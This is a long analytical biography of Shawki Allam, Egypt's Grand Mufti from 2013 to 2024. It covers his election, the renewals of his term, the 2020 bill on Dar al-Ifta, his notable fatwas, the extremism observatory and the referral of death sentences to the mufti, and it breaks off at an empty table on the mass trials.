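# Shawki Allam, Grand Mufti of Egypt from 2013 to 2024

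## The office of Grand Mufti and Allam's academic training

Shawki Ibrahim Abdel-Karim Allam is an Egyptian scholar of Islamic law who served as Grand Mufti of Egypt from February 2013 to 11 August 2024. The Grand Mufti is the state's senior issuer of religious legal opinions and heads Dar al-Ifta al-Misriyya (Dar al-Ifta), the government body that produces them. Allam was the nineteenth Grand Mufti and served under three heads of state: Mohamed Morsi, the acting president Adly Mansour and Abdel Fattah el-Sisi. He came from a university career at al-Azhar, Egypt's leading institution of Sunni learning. Al-Azhar's senior scholars elected him, whereas presidents had appointed earlier muftis. Observers disagree about how independent of the state he and his office were, and much of that disagreement stems from the office's purpose.

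### Fatwas, muftis and judges

A fatwa is a legal opinion on a question of Islamic law, normally not binding, given by a qualified scholar called a mufti. In the slightly narrower traditional definition, the mufti tells a questioner the ruling on a particular case and draws that ruling from evidence, which may be a text or an argument. Telling a shopkeeper who asks whether he owes alms on unsold stock is a fatwa, while a sermon in praise of charity is not. The medieval jurist al-Nawawi thought the work meritorious but dangerous, since the mufti stands as heir to the prophets and can still get the answer wrong.

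Muftis draw on Islamic jurisprudence (fiqh) to issue fatwas. Fiqh is the scholarly work of deriving rules of conduct from the sources of Islamic law, chiefly the Quran and the reported words and practice of the Prophet. It covers prayer and fasting as well as contracts, crime, marriage and inheritance, so muftis answer a far wider range of questions than lawyers do.

A judge also applies rules to cases, but his ruling binds the parties. Allam explained how he distinguishes the two roles in a television broadcast in November 2026, which the Egyptian newspaper Veto reported in *الفتوى ليست حكمًا قضائيًا* ("A fatwa is not a court ruling", 2026). He gave the example of a document issued by the state, which he said counts as proof against everyone. A mufti who believes it contains a mistake may not correct it on his own initiative. The courts handle errors of fact, and the mufti may give his opinion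 only when a judge refers the question to him.

Allam then considered the old question of whether a judge who is learned enough to give fatwas may do so. Many scholars were uneasy about this in commercial dealings, crime, family matters and inheritance, but not in matters of worship, where there are normally no opposing parties. For example, a woman might ask a judge in private whether her husband's words amounted to a divorce, and he might tell her they did. If the couple appear in his court months later and the evidence points the other way, he must either rule against his own fatwa, and look inconsistent, or let a private conversation decide the case. A litigant who foresaw this could seek the fatwa first to gain an advantage in court.

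On this account, the mufti gives opinions when asked and has no say over state documents unless a court consults him. A critic could call that deference, though it is also an ordinary division of labour. The gravest cases referred to him are capital ones, since a criminal court must ask for the Grand Mufti's opinion before it passes a death sentence. Allam's office called such referrals standard procedure, according to *Shawki Ibrahim Abdel-Karim Allam*, a profile in the magazine Open.

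### Dar al-Ifta, al-Azhar and the endowments ministry

Egypt has three main official religious institutions. Al-Azhar, which includes a mosque, a university and scholarly councils, trains scholars and represents Sunni learning. The Ministry of Religious Endowments administers charitable endowments and supervises mosques and their preachers. Dar al-Ifta answers questions from private individuals, courts and ministries.

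It isn't obvious why a country that already had al-Azhar needed Dar al-Ifta. Randa Attia (2019), in *شوقي علام.. مفتي الإعدامات المثير للجدل*, a hostile profile whose title calls Allam "the controversial mufti of executions", dates the founding to 21 November 1895. She places it in a long campaign, begun under the ruler Muhammad Ali Pasha in the first half of that century, to bring public life under central state institutions. She also passes on three explanations from political sociologists:

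- The state wanted to anchor Islam in its own structure, and several religious institutions did this better than one.
- The government wanted a religious centre of its own to weaken the head of al-Azhar, who had some independence from it.
- Egypt was moving towards secular, man-made law, and its new institutions needed a religious gloss.

These can all be true at once, and Attia grants that each has some merit, but her own verdict is harsher. She holds that since its foundation the office has served whoever ruled. She cites the Danish scholar Jakob Skovgaard-Petersen, whose doctoral thesis on Dar al-Ifta concluded, in her summary, that successive official muftis were central to serving state policy. If her summary is accurate, the thesis is good evidence about the job Allam inherited but much weaker evidence about how he did it, which has to be examined case by case.

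The Grand Mufti runs a government agency that is separate from al-Azhar, which is headed by the Grand Imam. Ahmed el-Tayeb has been Grand Imam since 2010, and Georgetown University's Berkley Center, in *Ahmed Al-Tayeb*, says he is widely regarded as a preeminent Sunni leader in the world. Al-Azhar's scholars chose Allam as Grand Mufti, and he had taught at their university. The two offices are easy to confuse. Ahram Online's *President Morsi approves new Grand Mufti* (2013) described Allam's post as Grand Mufti of al-Azhar, and the headline of an AFP report in Morocco World News, *New top Muslim cleric elected in Egypt* (2013), would suit the Grand Imam better.

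The two offices also tend to lead their holders to different politics, or at least did just before Allam's term. In *The Ideals and Interests in Intellectuals' Political Deliberations*, the sociologist Muhammad Amasha compared el-Tayeb with Ali Gomaa, Allam's predecessor, during the Arab Spring. Amasha argues that the two differed fundamentally, with Gomaa submitting to the state and el-Tayeb negotiating with it while avoiding confrontation, although other academics had labelled both "anti-revolutionary". One pair of men is too few to tell whether office or personality explains the difference, and the comparison does not include Allam. Still, it shows that "official cleric" is too broad a label, and it gives a standard for judging Allam, namely whether he submitted to the state or negotiated with it.

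Neither office has a monopoly on religious opinion. Ten years before Allam's election, Arigita Maza (2003), in *Algunas reflexiones sobre la autoridad islámica en el Egipto contemporáneo*, identified new technologies as a key reason Islamic knowledge had reached a wider public and Egyptians had begun to argue publicly about who holds religious authority.

### What a mufti's opinion can change

A fatwa can make a law easier to pass, although it is not itself law, and ministries have asked for fatwas for that reason. In April 1979 the legislation department of the Ministry of Justice wrote to ask whether Islamic law permits the death penalty for kidnapping children, and for kidnapping women in order to assault them sexually. Dar al-Ifta started its reply from the five things that jurists say the law exists to protect: religion, life, offspring, property and reason. It then distinguished the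 penalties fixed by religious texts (hudud) from discretionary ones (ta'zir), which are up to the ruler and can include execution if he thinks policy requires it.

The ministry therefore received permission but no instruction. This fits the idea that Dar al-Ifta supplies religious grounding for state law fairly well. It also shows how the rules of jurisprudence can themselves leave a decision to the government, without any mufti having to bend them.

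The dispute over oral divorce is a better test of Allam, because the president and al-Azhar disagreed. A Muslim husband in Egypt can end his marriage by pronouncing a formula, and the dispute was over whether the divorce is valid if he never registers it. On 24 January 2017 Sisi called for an end to oral divorce. Al-Azhar's Council of Senior Scholars, which had elected Allam, answered that a spoken divorce that meets the legal conditions takes effect without witnesses or registration, and that Muslims had settled this in the Prophet's time.

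Attia puts Allam on the president's side, and her heading has him ruling that an oral divorce counts only if documented. But in the remarks she quotes, he says nearly the opposite. He said on television that existing family law and the practice of courts and muftis gave no support for treating an unregistered divorce as void. When Dar al-Ifta looked into a case and found that a divorce had taken place, it said so and told the questioner to register it, as the law required of husbands within thirty days. He did offer Sisi a process, in which parliament should look at the benefits and harms of oral divorce and at the need to amend the law, with contributions from sociologists, research centres and scholars of sharia (Islamic law).

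That position is softer than the council's flat refusal, and Attia is right that it suited the president, because it kept open a question that al-Azhar wanted closed. But Allam did not announce a new rule on request, and in Amasha's terms this case looks more like bargaining than submission.

Dialogue Across Borders also reports Allam telling an audience that consulting specialists in each field is the best way to build sound awareness. In a November 2019 speech quoted by Attia, he said that Dar al-Ifta had sought help from the state statistics agency, among others, on population questions. This is sensible practice for a mufti, since a good ruling depends on accurate facts. But he also said in the speech that public affairs were no longer a field for just anyone to talk about. Attia takes this as an attempt to silence laymen, and the remark does seem to be about more than evidence.

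Most fatwas concern smaller things. Attia lists several of Allam's that caused argument, and they give a fair idea of how a mufti reasons:

- **The telephone during prayer.** A worshipper expecting a very important call may break off to answer it, if missing it would cause harm or a loss he could not make good. His own strong expectation is enough to go on. Afterwards he starts the prayer again.
- **Gold on a man's watch.** A report about the Prophet forbids wearing gold except in small pieces. Many jurists allow a little when it forms part of something else, because gold does not rust. Watch hands fall under that permission.
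- **Women working abroad.** A woman may travel without a male relative if she will be safe and her guardian agrees. Allam cited changed conditions in Egyptian society, and a saying of the Prophet that foresees a woman travelling alone to Mecca, afraid of nobody but God.

Nobody has to follow these fatwas, so it is unclear how many people do, but demand for them is large. According to a 2008 report, from Gomaa's time as Grand Mufti, the office issued about 5,000 a week, and about a dozen junior muftis handled the routine ones by telephone and internet.

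### A jurist from Beheira

Allam comes from El Delengat in Beheira, a governorate in the Nile Delta. Arab News' *FaceOf* (2018) gives his year of birth as 1961. His recorded birthday is 12 August, so he was 51 when he was elected in February 2013.

He took his doctorate in 1996 with a thesis of 377 pages on criminal procedure. Allam (1996), in *إيقاف سير الدعوى الجنائية وإنماؤها بدون حكم في الفقه الإسلامي والقانون الوضعي*, compared how Islamic jurisprudence and state law suspend a criminal case, or end it without a judgment. (The library record has a misprint here. The fifth word, as printed, means "growing" the case, and only "ending" makes sense.)

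The subject is narrower and more technical than one might expect from a future Grand Mufti, and it suits comparison because the two systems start from different places. Under Egyptian state law of the 1990s, whether a case ended or paused depended mostly on events and time limits. A prosecution lapsed when the accused died or the limitation period ran out, and a court suspended the trial of someone who had become too mentally ill to defend himself. In Islamic jurisprudence, the first question is whose right the crime violated. A murder victim's heirs can give up their claim to retaliation by pardoning the killer or accepting compensation. The fixed penalties mostly count as God's right, so a private person generally cannot stop such a case once it has reached the judge. The ruler has the most latitude over discretionary penalties, including the power to pardon. A comparison requires working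 out which of these grounds for ending or suspending a case have a counterpart in the other system. Seventeen years later Allam took an office that criminal courts consult in their gravest cases, so he was already familiar with the relevant law.

Sources disagree about where he earned the degree. Arab News and Al Arabiya's *Grand Mufti Shawki Allam* both credit it to al-Azhar, but the librarians of Cairo University's Faculty of Law catalogued the thesis as a doctorate from their own department of Islamic sharia. The two news outlets use almost the same sentence, so they are probably copying a single biography. The catalogue entry describes the thesis itself, with a shelf number and the page range of the bibliography. However, the misprint shows that the entry was carelessly made, and a library can mislabel a copy of another university's thesis. Cairo University seems somewhat more likely.

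Allam made his career at al-Azhar. Before his election he chaired the department of jurisprudence at its Faculty of Sharia and Law in Tanta, a city in the Nile Delta. Al-Azhar had taught law in modern faculties since 1931, when its first Faculty of Sharia opened. A jurisprudence department teaches the rules branch by branch, from worship through commercial dealings, crime and family law to inheritance. For each rule, students learn where the Sunni schools of law differ and what evidence each school relies on. A mufti needs this knowledge when a questioner's case falls between two established answers.

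The faculty also covers state law, and its scholars in that field often draw on Islamic jurisprudence. *Cassation Litigation in Positive Law* (Yusuf, 2020), from the Tanta department of private law, examines cassation in the light of Islamic jurisprudence. Cassation, an institution with roots in France, is an appeal to the highest court on points of law. Allam's thesis took the same approach 24 years earlier, studying a subject in state law in the light of Islamic jurisprudence.

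A Grand Mufti does not have to come from this background. Allam's successor, Nazir Ayyad, also studied in Tanta, but at the faculty of theology. *Egypt's Grand Mufti*, from Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta, lists all three of Ayyad's degrees under Islamic creed and philosophy.

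## How Allam gained, kept and left office

Allam took office in 2013 under a rule introduced in January 2012, when the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces, the generals who had governed Egypt since the fall of President Hosni Mubarak, amended the 1961 law on al-Azhar. The amendments revived the Council of Senior Scholars, which, as the Carnegie Endowment (2013) explains, could now elect the Grand Imam and nominate the Grand Mufti. The president still had to issue the decree of appointment.

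The generals' motives are unclear. In *Al-Azhar on the Tightrope* (2013), the researcher Ahmed Morsy complained that they had issued the law days before the elected parliament first met, and that a year later nobody knew what terms they had agreed with el-Tayeb. The usual explanation, given in the Berkley Center's *Sisi's Appropriation of Islam Undermines Egypt's Religious Soft Power*, is that they wanted a counterweight to the Salafis and the Muslim Brotherhood, the Islamist movement whose candidate, Mohamed Morsi, won the presidency in June 2012.

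### The vote of 11 February 2013

Ali Gomaa reached the retirement age of 60 in 2012, and the generals gave him one extra year. Daily News Egypt, citing the state newspaper Al-Ahram, wrote that President Morsi refused him another.

According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Egypt*, the council wanted a successor who held a doctorate, knew Islamic jurisprudence well, had a reputation for piety, followed al-Azhar's moderate approach and belonged to no party. He also had to be under 60. Every council member was older than that, so they had to look outside the council.

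Daily News Egypt lists two further conditions, fluency in a foreign language and study at al-Azhar up to the doctorate. If the council applied the second, a doctorate from Cairo University would have disqualified Allam. This gives some support to the newspapers that say his degree is from al-Azhar, though Asharq Al-Awsat's version of the rule requires only a doctorate.

The list of candidates shrank from twenty-five to nine and then to three, all of them jurisprudence professors at al-Azhar: Attiya al-Sayed Fayyad and Farahat Abdel Aati Saad from Cairo, and Allam from Tanta. On Monday 11 February the members voted by secret ballot. Gomaa, the outgoing mufti and chair of the screening committee, counted the votes while el-Tayeb's legal adviser supervised. Al-Azhar sources told Asharq Al-Awsat that el-Tayeb neither voted nor sat on the committee because he did not want to sway the members.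 His abstention probably limited his influence less than it might seem, because the 2012 law had let him pick the council's first members.

Morsi signed the decree on 18 February, and Dar al-Ifta held the inauguration on Sunday 3 March, a day before the appointment took effect. *Egypt's top cleric not from Brotherhood* (2013), a Reuters story published by IOL, gave Allam's age as 55, citing the mufti's office, and predicted that he would serve until he was 60. He was in fact 51, and he stayed in office for more than eleven years.

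Ahram Online called the vote that chose Allam the first ever held for a Grand Mufti, and Asharq Al-Awsat agreed, but an AP report in The Times of Israel, *Egypt’s chooses new grand mufti*, called it the first in six decades. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, the head of al-Azhar had previously put forward a single name, and the president appointed him.

Allam appears to have been the first mufti ever elected. AP's figure of six decades may belong to the office of Grand Imam. Al-Azhar's scholars elected the Grand Imam until Gamal Abdel Nasser made the post a presidential appointment. Nasser's era began in the 1950s, roughly six decades before 2013. The Carnegie Endowment writes that the 2012 law "restored" the council's right to nominate the mufti, but an earlier right to nominate would not amount to a ballot among three finalists, and these accounts include no earlier mufti who won one.

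### Whom Allam defeated

AFP reported that Allam beat the runner-up, Fayyad, whom it described as a member of the Muslim Brotherhood. Reuters reported that the Brotherhood's candidate, Abdel Rahman al-Bar, did not reach the top three. AFP's story, published in Business Recorder as *Dr Abdel Karim elected as next mufti of Egypt*, also says that al-Bar missed the shortlist.

There is little evidence that Fayyad was a member of the Brotherhood. He had written commentaries for its website, and AFP says later in its report only that he "was reported to have been" in the movement. The council also had a rule against party ties, and an al-Azhar source told Asharq Al-Awsat that al-Bar, who sat on the Brotherhood's Guidance Bureau, failed that condition. If so, the rule should also have kept any known current member off the final ballot. Either Fayyad was at most a former member or a sympathiser,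 or the council applied its rule to al-Bar but not to the lesser-known Fayyad.

Insiders told Reuters that the Brotherhood pushed for al-Bar despite warnings that his candidacy would look like a power grab. But al-Bar denied to AP that he had been a candidate, saying Egypt was full of men qualified for the post.

### What observers took the vote to mean

Reuters treated the result as a rebuff to the Brotherhood. A senior official in the mufti's office told the agency that some council members seemed to have changed their minds because of strong public resistance to al-Bar. The official worked for Gomaa, who was not neutral about his replacement, but the timing supports the official's account. The council met amid protests against Morsi, on the second anniversary of Mubarak's resignation. If the result was a defeat for Morsi, he accepted it quietly and approved Allam within a week.

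The Carnegie Endowment saw a shift in the balance between institutions, because the Grand Mufti had traditionally been a rival to the Grand Imam and the power to name him brought the post under al-Azhar's influence. This reading is more durable, since it doesn't depend on who the candidates were. Ahmed Morsy was less impressed by al-Azhar's new freedom, since the government still controlled its money through the endowments ministry, and the constitutional article that declared al-Azhar autonomous ended by making all its provisions subject to ordinary law. He still thought that a victory for al-Bar would have significantly increased the Brotherhood's control over al-Azhar.

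Both readings concern al-Azhar's freedom more than the mufti's. The scholars nominated Allam, but he owed his renewal to the president.

Nearly everyone described him as a man without party ties. He told Asharq Al-Awsat that his position was religious and that he would not talk about politics. He broke that promise in the summer, when the army removed Morsi after mass protests. The New Arab's *Sisi appoints Nazir Ayyad as Egypt's new grand mufti* (2024), which is critical of Allam, says that he supported the demonstrations and later called the army's takeover a "prophetic miracle". An admirer, Ihab Nafie, likewise praised him in the state-owned weekly Aqidati in August 2021 for backing the institutions of the state from the first moments of the 30 June protests.

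### The 2020 bill on Dar al-Ifta

Allam's first term ended in March 2017 after four years, and Sisi, by then president, renewed his appointment. Before the second term ended, members of parliament tried to change the rules governing his office.

Osama al-Abd, who chaired parliament's religious endowments committee, and several colleagues introduced the bill, which parliament approved provisionally on 19 July 2020. It covered how the state would select the Grand Mufti and his aides and how they would work (Essam El-Din, 2020, *Regulating fatwas*). Al-Abd said it would curb the large number of bizarre fatwas and give Dar al-Ifta financial, technical and administrative independence.

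The dispute was over whom Dar al-Ifta should be independent from. The bill would have moved it under the cabinet and had the president appoint the mufti instead of the council electing him, according to a later analysis by the Carnegie Endowment. On that description, the office would have become more independent of al-Azhar but less independent of the government. Allam attended when parliament began discussing the bill, according to Gulf News' *Sunni Muslim world’s most prestigious religious institution refutes articles of draft law*, but his attendance alone does not show whether he wanted it to pass.

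Some coverage overstated the change. Presidents had appointed the mufti before 2012, but ConstitutionNet (2020), summarising a Middle East Eye article, said that the president would gain this right "for the first time". Al-Azhar stood to lose its say over who ran Dar al-Ifta, but Middle East Eye's *Egypt's al-Azhar poised to be stripped of its power* described it as losing control over the institution itself. Dar al-Ifta had belonged administratively to the Ministry of Justice since its foundation, as Arab Center Washington DC's *An Old, Ongoing Struggle* points out.

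El-Tayeb opposed the bill on constitutional grounds. He wrote to the speaker, Ali Abdel Aal, asking to attend the plenary debate if parliament insisted on going ahead. Daily News Egypt (2020) reported his argument that the constitution makes al-Azhar the main reference in Islamic affairs, and that because issuing fatwas is an Islamic affair, al-Azhar should supervise it. The last step is weak because an institution can be the main authority on a subject without supervising every public body that deals with it, and Dar al-Ifta had been a separate body for 125 years.

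But the State Council, the judicial body that reviews draft laws, sided with el-Tayeb. It found that the bill contradicted Article 7 of the constitution, which guarantees al-Azhar's independence. Parliament dropped the bill on 24 August. El-Tayeb praised the withdrawal that evening as proof that Egypt respected its institutions, according to Salaam Gateway's *Al-Azhar praises withdrawal of Egypt Dar Al-Ifta’s controversial draft law* (2020).

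So the council kept its right to nominate. The episode shows that al-Azhar could still defeat a parliamentary majority when the constitution and the judges supported its position.

### Staying on past sixty

Allam's second term was due to end in early March 2021, five months before his sixtieth birthday. On 24 February Sisi extended it to 12 August, the birthday itself. Mohammed (2021), in *Al-Sisi renews Shawki Allam appointment as Grand Mufti*, identifies the order as Decree 62 of 2021. The ground was simple. Allam had not yet reached retirement age, and the Council of Senior Scholars had asked the president to let him reach it. Egypt Today's *Sisi extends Grand Mufti's mandate until August* (2021) reported the extension together with the procedure for choosing his successor:

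1. A month before the mandate ends, the Grand Imam convenes the council.
2. The council settles on three eligible candidates.
3. It votes by secret ballot with two-thirds of its members attending, and the winner needs an absolute majority of those present.
4. The Grand Imam sends the winner's name to the president, who issues the appointment.

On 10 August 2021, Sisi issued Decree 338, which classed Dar al-Ifta as a body of a special nature. Dar al-Ifta's *Egypt's President extends service of Egypt's Mufti for another year* (2021) explained that this effectively exempted the office from the civil service law. On 11 August, Sisi issued Decree 339, which kept Allam on for a year from 12 August.

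That law is *Law No. 81 of 2016*, which Egypt's House of Representatives (2016) passed to govern staff in ministries, government agencies and public authorities. Its opening article exempts bodies only where "their establishing laws or decrees provide otherwise". The 2021 decree did not establish the office, which was founded in 1895, so the exemption probably needed another legal basis. The Carnegie Endowment finds that basis in the law's Article 21, whose definition of a "special nature" the decree borrowed. Carnegie also regards the decree as Sisi's response to the failure of the 2020 bill.

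This is a fair reading of the sequence, but the decree did less than the bill would have done. It changed the institution's status, but neither Dar al-Ifta's statement nor Aqidati's report mentions any change to how a mufti is nominated, and a presidential decree cannot repeal the al-Azhar law, from which the council's right comes. Serving past 60 was not new either, since the generals had allowed Gomaa to do so in 2012. Decree 338 seems to have given lasting legal cover to such extensions, which rulers had previously granted as one-offs.

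It did change Allam's position, though. The council had asked for the extension in February, but the August announcements mentioned only the president's decision, and Allam now held office a year at a time. He thanked Sisi for his trust, as any official would have. Aqidati also quoted him addressing the president and vowing to God to keep to the same course for as long as he had a pulse. Even allowing for the conventions of such statements, that vow is very different from his statement "I will not talk about politics".

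Allam's extra year ran out in August 2022, but he remained in office, so Sisi presumably renewed him again. The official gazette published another one-year decree on 13 August 2023, a day after Allam turned 62. Egypt Today (2023) didn't give the decree's legal basis, but repeated that a nominee for mufti must be under 60. Most likely, the age limit applies to new candidates, and the decree was based on Dar al-Ifta's special status covering a sitting mufti.

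### The succession of 2024

Al-Azhar announced Allam's successor on Sunday 11 August 2024, near the end of that last year. Sisi had appointed Nazir Ayyad, secretary-general of al-Azhar's Islamic Research Academy, for four years. Dar Al-Ifta's *Succeeding Dr. Shawki Allam, Dr. Nazir Ayad appointed new Grand Mufti* cites al-Azhar's statement that the appointment followed a recommendation from el-Tayeb.

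In 2013 al-Azhar publicised the secret ballot and el-Tayeb named all three finalists. The 2024 announcement included neither a shortlist nor any reference to a vote. The council may still have voted, since the Grand Imam normally submits a name as the last step of the procedure. Or el-Tayeb may have chosen Ayyad himself, which would be close to the practice before 2012. The wording fits the second possibility somewhat better, given how proud al-Azhar had been of its first election, but an omission from a short press statement is weak evidence.

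Al-Azhar kept a role in choosing the mufti either way, which the 2020 bill would have put in doubt. Ayyad also began with a fixed four-year term, which gave him more security than Allam had in his last three years.

### Allam in the Senate

Fourteen months later Allam returned to public office, again by presidential decree, as a member of the Senate, the mainly advisory upper chamber of Egypt's parliament. The president appoints a third of its 300 members, and Egypt Today's *Egypt’s president appoints final third of Senate with 12 women* (2025) lists Allam among the 100 people Sisi chose in October 2025. Egypt Independent's *Former minister Sahar Nasr appointed to Egyptian Senate* (2025) dates the publication of the order, Decree 575 of 2025, to 11 October.

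Allam's Senate seat could be seen as a reward for loyalty or equally as a routine honour for a retired dignitary, and the other appointments don't settle which it was. Sisi's list included former ministers, judges, several party leaders, a novelist and an actor, according to *El-Sisi reshapes Senate, dropping 91 out of 100 senators* (Napolion, 2025). Only nine of his 2020 appointees kept their places, including Youssef Amer, who had previously chaired the committee on religious affairs and endowments.

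Allam took over that committee for the Senate's first session. The chamber announced its committee leaders on 26 October 2025, according to the Egyptian Center for Women's Rights' *Absence of Women from Heading Specialized Committees in the Senate* (2025). Amer regained the chair on 6 October 2026, a little under a year later. Veto reported that this was the only change of chairman among the fourteen committees, but did not report why it happened or whether Allam had stood again.

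Allam lost the chair but is most likely still a senator. Under the Senate's rules, each committee elects its officers from among its own members at the start of every annual session. Senators had also been able to switch committees the week before, so Allam may have moved to another one. The Senate's term runs from 2025 to 2030, according to EnterpriseAM's *Essam Farid tapped as president of the Senate*. Later that October, Veto described Allam only as the former mufti, but it had used the same title when it reported his replacement as chairman.

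## Leading Dar al-Ifta: fatwas, extremism and death sentences

Allam saw very few of the questions that Dar al-Ifta answered while he ran it. According to Dar al-Ifta's *A Year in Review*, the office issued 1.6 million fatwas in 2023, his last full year, which averages about 4,400 a day.

Ahmad (2013), in *The interconnection of legal and social norms in the practice of fatwa-giving*, describes the system Allam inherited. Ahmad sat in on 140 sessions at Dar al-Ifta in July 2012, eight months before Allam took over. A question went first to a fatwa trustee, a mufti still in training. If the trustee couldn't answer it, it went to a junior mufti and then to the senior muftis of the fatwa council. The Grand Mufti mostly received problems that were new, or so complicated that they needed fresh legal reasoning.

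He shaped the other answers indirectly by leading the committee that agreed on standard rulings. The staff then had to decide whether one applied to a case. The rule on maintenance, for example, is that dependants must have enough to live on, but the mufti hearing the case has to judge whether a particular sum is enough for a particular person.

People could ask questions by telephone, post, fax, website or app, or in person at a trustee's office, according to Dar al-Ifta's list of services. Anyone who wanted a written fatwa handed in the question at the front desk and received a date for collecting the stamped answer. Separate services calculated inheritance shares, mediated between spouses and replied in writing to courts.

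Ahmad found that muftis often refused to deal with marital disputes unless the couple came in person. In divorce cases the husband described what had happened, and the mufti consulted the wife only if the husband had forgotten or was unsure. The muftis explained that the husband's words and intention decide whether a divorce counts. Family matters made up 65% of the fatwas in 2023.

The number of fatwas Dar al-Ifta issued each year more than tripled under Allam. Dialogue Across Borders gives 471,808 for 2012, the year before he took office. Abdallah's *Dar Al-Ifta issues year-end report* gives more than 630,000 for 2015, and CairoScene's *Over 1.5 Million Fatwas Issued by Dar Al-Ifta in 2022* gives 1,563,250. These are the office's own figures, and the 2012 count already included answers given by telephone and online. The number probably grew in part because it had become easier to ask for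 a fatwa.

### Dogs, alms and the Brotherhood

Dar al-Ifta does not tie itself to one school of law. *الفتوى والإفتاء* ("Fatwas and fatwa-giving"), an Egyptian doctoral paper, describes its method. The office starts from the four Sunni schools, but may prefer a view from four other schools or from one of more than eighty early jurists if the evidence for it is stronger, or if people's needs or the public interest call for it. A mufti with that much choice can nearly always find a respectable authority for the answer he wants, so the views he chooses help show what he himself favours.

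Allam's best-known choice was to treat dogs as pure animals, a position he stated on the Sada al-Balad television channel on 17 August 2020. Morocco World News (2020) reported that a worshipper who has washed for prayer and then gets dog saliva on his skin or clothes may pray without washing again. Egypt Independent's *Are dogs ritually impure* noted that most schools consider dogs ritually impure, but Allam said that Dar al-Ifta followed the Maliki school, which does not.

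Other schools reject the Maliki view that dogs are pure because the Prophet said that people should wash a vessel seven times after a dog has drunk from it. They argue that there would be no reason to wash it unless the dog were impure. In an interview covered by Egypt Independent's *Mixing with dogs during Ramadan not wrong*, Allam gave Malik's answer that the washing is an act of devotion, which believers perform because they have been told to, and doesn't imply that the animal is impure. He compared it to using the miswak, a twig for cleaning the teeth, which the Prophet said purifies the mouth, though nobody concludes from this that mouths are impure.

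This was less daring than it looked, because his predecessor Ali Gomaa had said much the same in 2014, according to Egyptian Streets' *Dogs are not impure says prominent Islamic scholar* (2014). An undated answer on Dar al-Ifta's website, *Concern about touching dogs in western countries*, also relies on Malik, but presents his view as the basis for fatwas in the West. If Dar al-Ifta ever meant to limit the view to the West, Allam dropped that limit.

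In August 2017, Attia reports, Allam ruled that zakat, the yearly alms Muslims owe, could pay for army and police units fighting terrorism. Zakat may go only to purposes listed in the Quran, which include spending "in the way of God". Allam said that early scholars had taken this to include weapons and soldiers fighting the enemy, and that the fight against terrorism was a struggle of the same kind.

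The old interpretation is standard, but treating police work inside Egypt as equivalent to war against an outside enemy is new. Whether the two are equivalent depends on what one thinks the police were doing. Attia reports fears that the government would use the fatwa to take control of charitable money. Allam permitted such payments, but in the remarks she quotes he did not require them.

He reasoned similarly in October 2019, when the newspaper Al-Watan asked him about joining the Muslim Brotherhood. He answered that Islam forbids membership of groups that permit killing, and that the Brotherhood is such a group, so joining it is forbidden. Hardly any Muslim scholar would dispute the general rule, so the argument depends on the claim about the Brotherhood, which the government had declared a terrorist organisation in 2013. The Brotherhood denies the charge. Allam also wanted proven members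 removed from public posts, but only through legal procedures.

Dar al-Ifta's fatwa that abstaining from the March 2018 presidential election was a sin is harder to defend as ordinary jurisprudence. Allam also called for a heavy turnout. Sisi's only challenger had previously campaigned for him, and opponents were urging a boycott, so abstaining was the main form of opposition left to voters.

### The observatory

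In January 2014 Dar al-Ifta set up an observatory to monitor fatwas that declare other Muslims to be unbelievers. Extremists use this practice, called takfir, to justify killing. Al-Monitor (2014) linked the decision to recent political fatwas. On 5 January the Kuwaiti scholar Ajeel al-Nashmi had issued one calling for the death of Sisi, then a general. Other fatwas forbade Egyptians to take part in the coming constitutional referendum.

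The project responded to both a call for murder and a call to stay away from the polls, so it had a political side from the beginning, alongside a real problem with violence. Four years later, the same office issued its own fatwa on whether people had to vote.

The staff were to follow takfiri fatwas and articles around the clock, according to Dar al-Ifta, while Allam wrote a weekly article in response. Asharq Al-Awsat described them tracking audio, video and social media and preparing studies for the public. One item they collected was a booklet that Islamic State gave out in Mosul, described in Dar al-Ifta's *QSIS seeks to recruit more combatants and destabilize the Arab states*. It classed every Arab state except Iraq and Syria as non-Muslim and told all Muslims to migrate to the caliphate. (QSIS, for "al-Qaeda Separatists in Iraq and Syria", was Dar al-Ifta's own name for the group, since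 it objected to the word "Islamic".)

The observatory's first report covered the influence of politics on takfiri fatwas since the uprising of January 2011. Dar al-Ifta's *The fatwa monitoring observatory* described such fatwas as permits for killing. The third report covered the damage that extremist fatwas did to Islam's image in the West, using the Nigerian group Boko Haram as an example. Dar al-Ifta also published a magazine, Insight, to counter Islamic State's Dabiq, and spent years on a guide to combating extremism that covered the Muslim Brotherhood as well as Islamic State. Allam called the Brotherhood violent from its beginning, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Dar Iftaa Asserts Relation between Muslim Brotherhood, Terrorist Organizations*.

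It is hard to tell whether any of this worked. Amwal Al Ghad's *Daesh ideology, discourse failed* reported that the observatory had studied Islamic State's activity from 2014 to 2018 and concluded that the group's ideology and message had failed. But Islamic State lost Mosul and Raqqa to military campaigns in 2017, which would explain most of its decline. The reports and magazines show that Dar al-Ifta made an effort, but its publicity includes no evidence that readers changed their minds or that fewer people joined the group.

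### Referral to the mufti

Allam's adviser Ibrahim Negm explained the referral of capital cases in *The role of Egypt’s Grand Mufti in upholding death sentences demystified*, a defence of his employer. According to Negm, Article 381 of the criminal procedure code requires the referral once the hearings are over and the judges have agreed unanimously on death. The court has not yet passed sentence at that point, although newspapers often report the referral as a death sentence.

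The file then goes to three senior appeal-court judges who advise the mufti. They must work inside Dar al-Ifta's building, and no paper may leave it. They consider what Islamic law would prescribe for the offence: retaliation for murder, one of the fixed penalties, a discretionary penalty, or nothing. Allam then read the case and gave his opinion. He was supposed to support execution only on unequivocal evidence. Negm cited the old maxim that it is better for a judge to err in pardoning than in punishing, and the example of Caliph Umar, who suspended the penalty for theft during a famine.

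The court can ignore the mufti's answer. *الفتوى والإفتاء* records that muftis' fatwas in court cases were once binding on judges, under regulations of 1856 and 1880. The 1897 regulation for the sharia courts ended that, and Egypt later abolished those courts. The court must still ask for the mufti's opinion, but under the code that applied in Allam's time, it could go ahead without one if it received no reply within ten days. The arrangement makes sense if the judges are responsible for the verdict, because they have heard the witnesses and the mufti has only the papers.

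In practice the opinion carries some weight. Egypt Independent wrote that courts customarily adopt it, but also noted in *Mufti to decide on death sentence for 529 Brotherhood suspects* that many people see the mufti as a rubber stamp. Both could be true if muftis seldom disagree with judges. Outsiders can't easily check this because the opinions are confidential.

### The mass trials

After the army removed Morsi in July 2013, courts began referring defendants' cases to the mufti by the hundred. The largest groups of defendants came from Minya, in Upper Egypt. Crowds there had attacked two police stations that August after security forces killed large numbers of protesters in Cairo.

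| Case | Referred to the mufti | Trial court's final decision |
|---|---|---|
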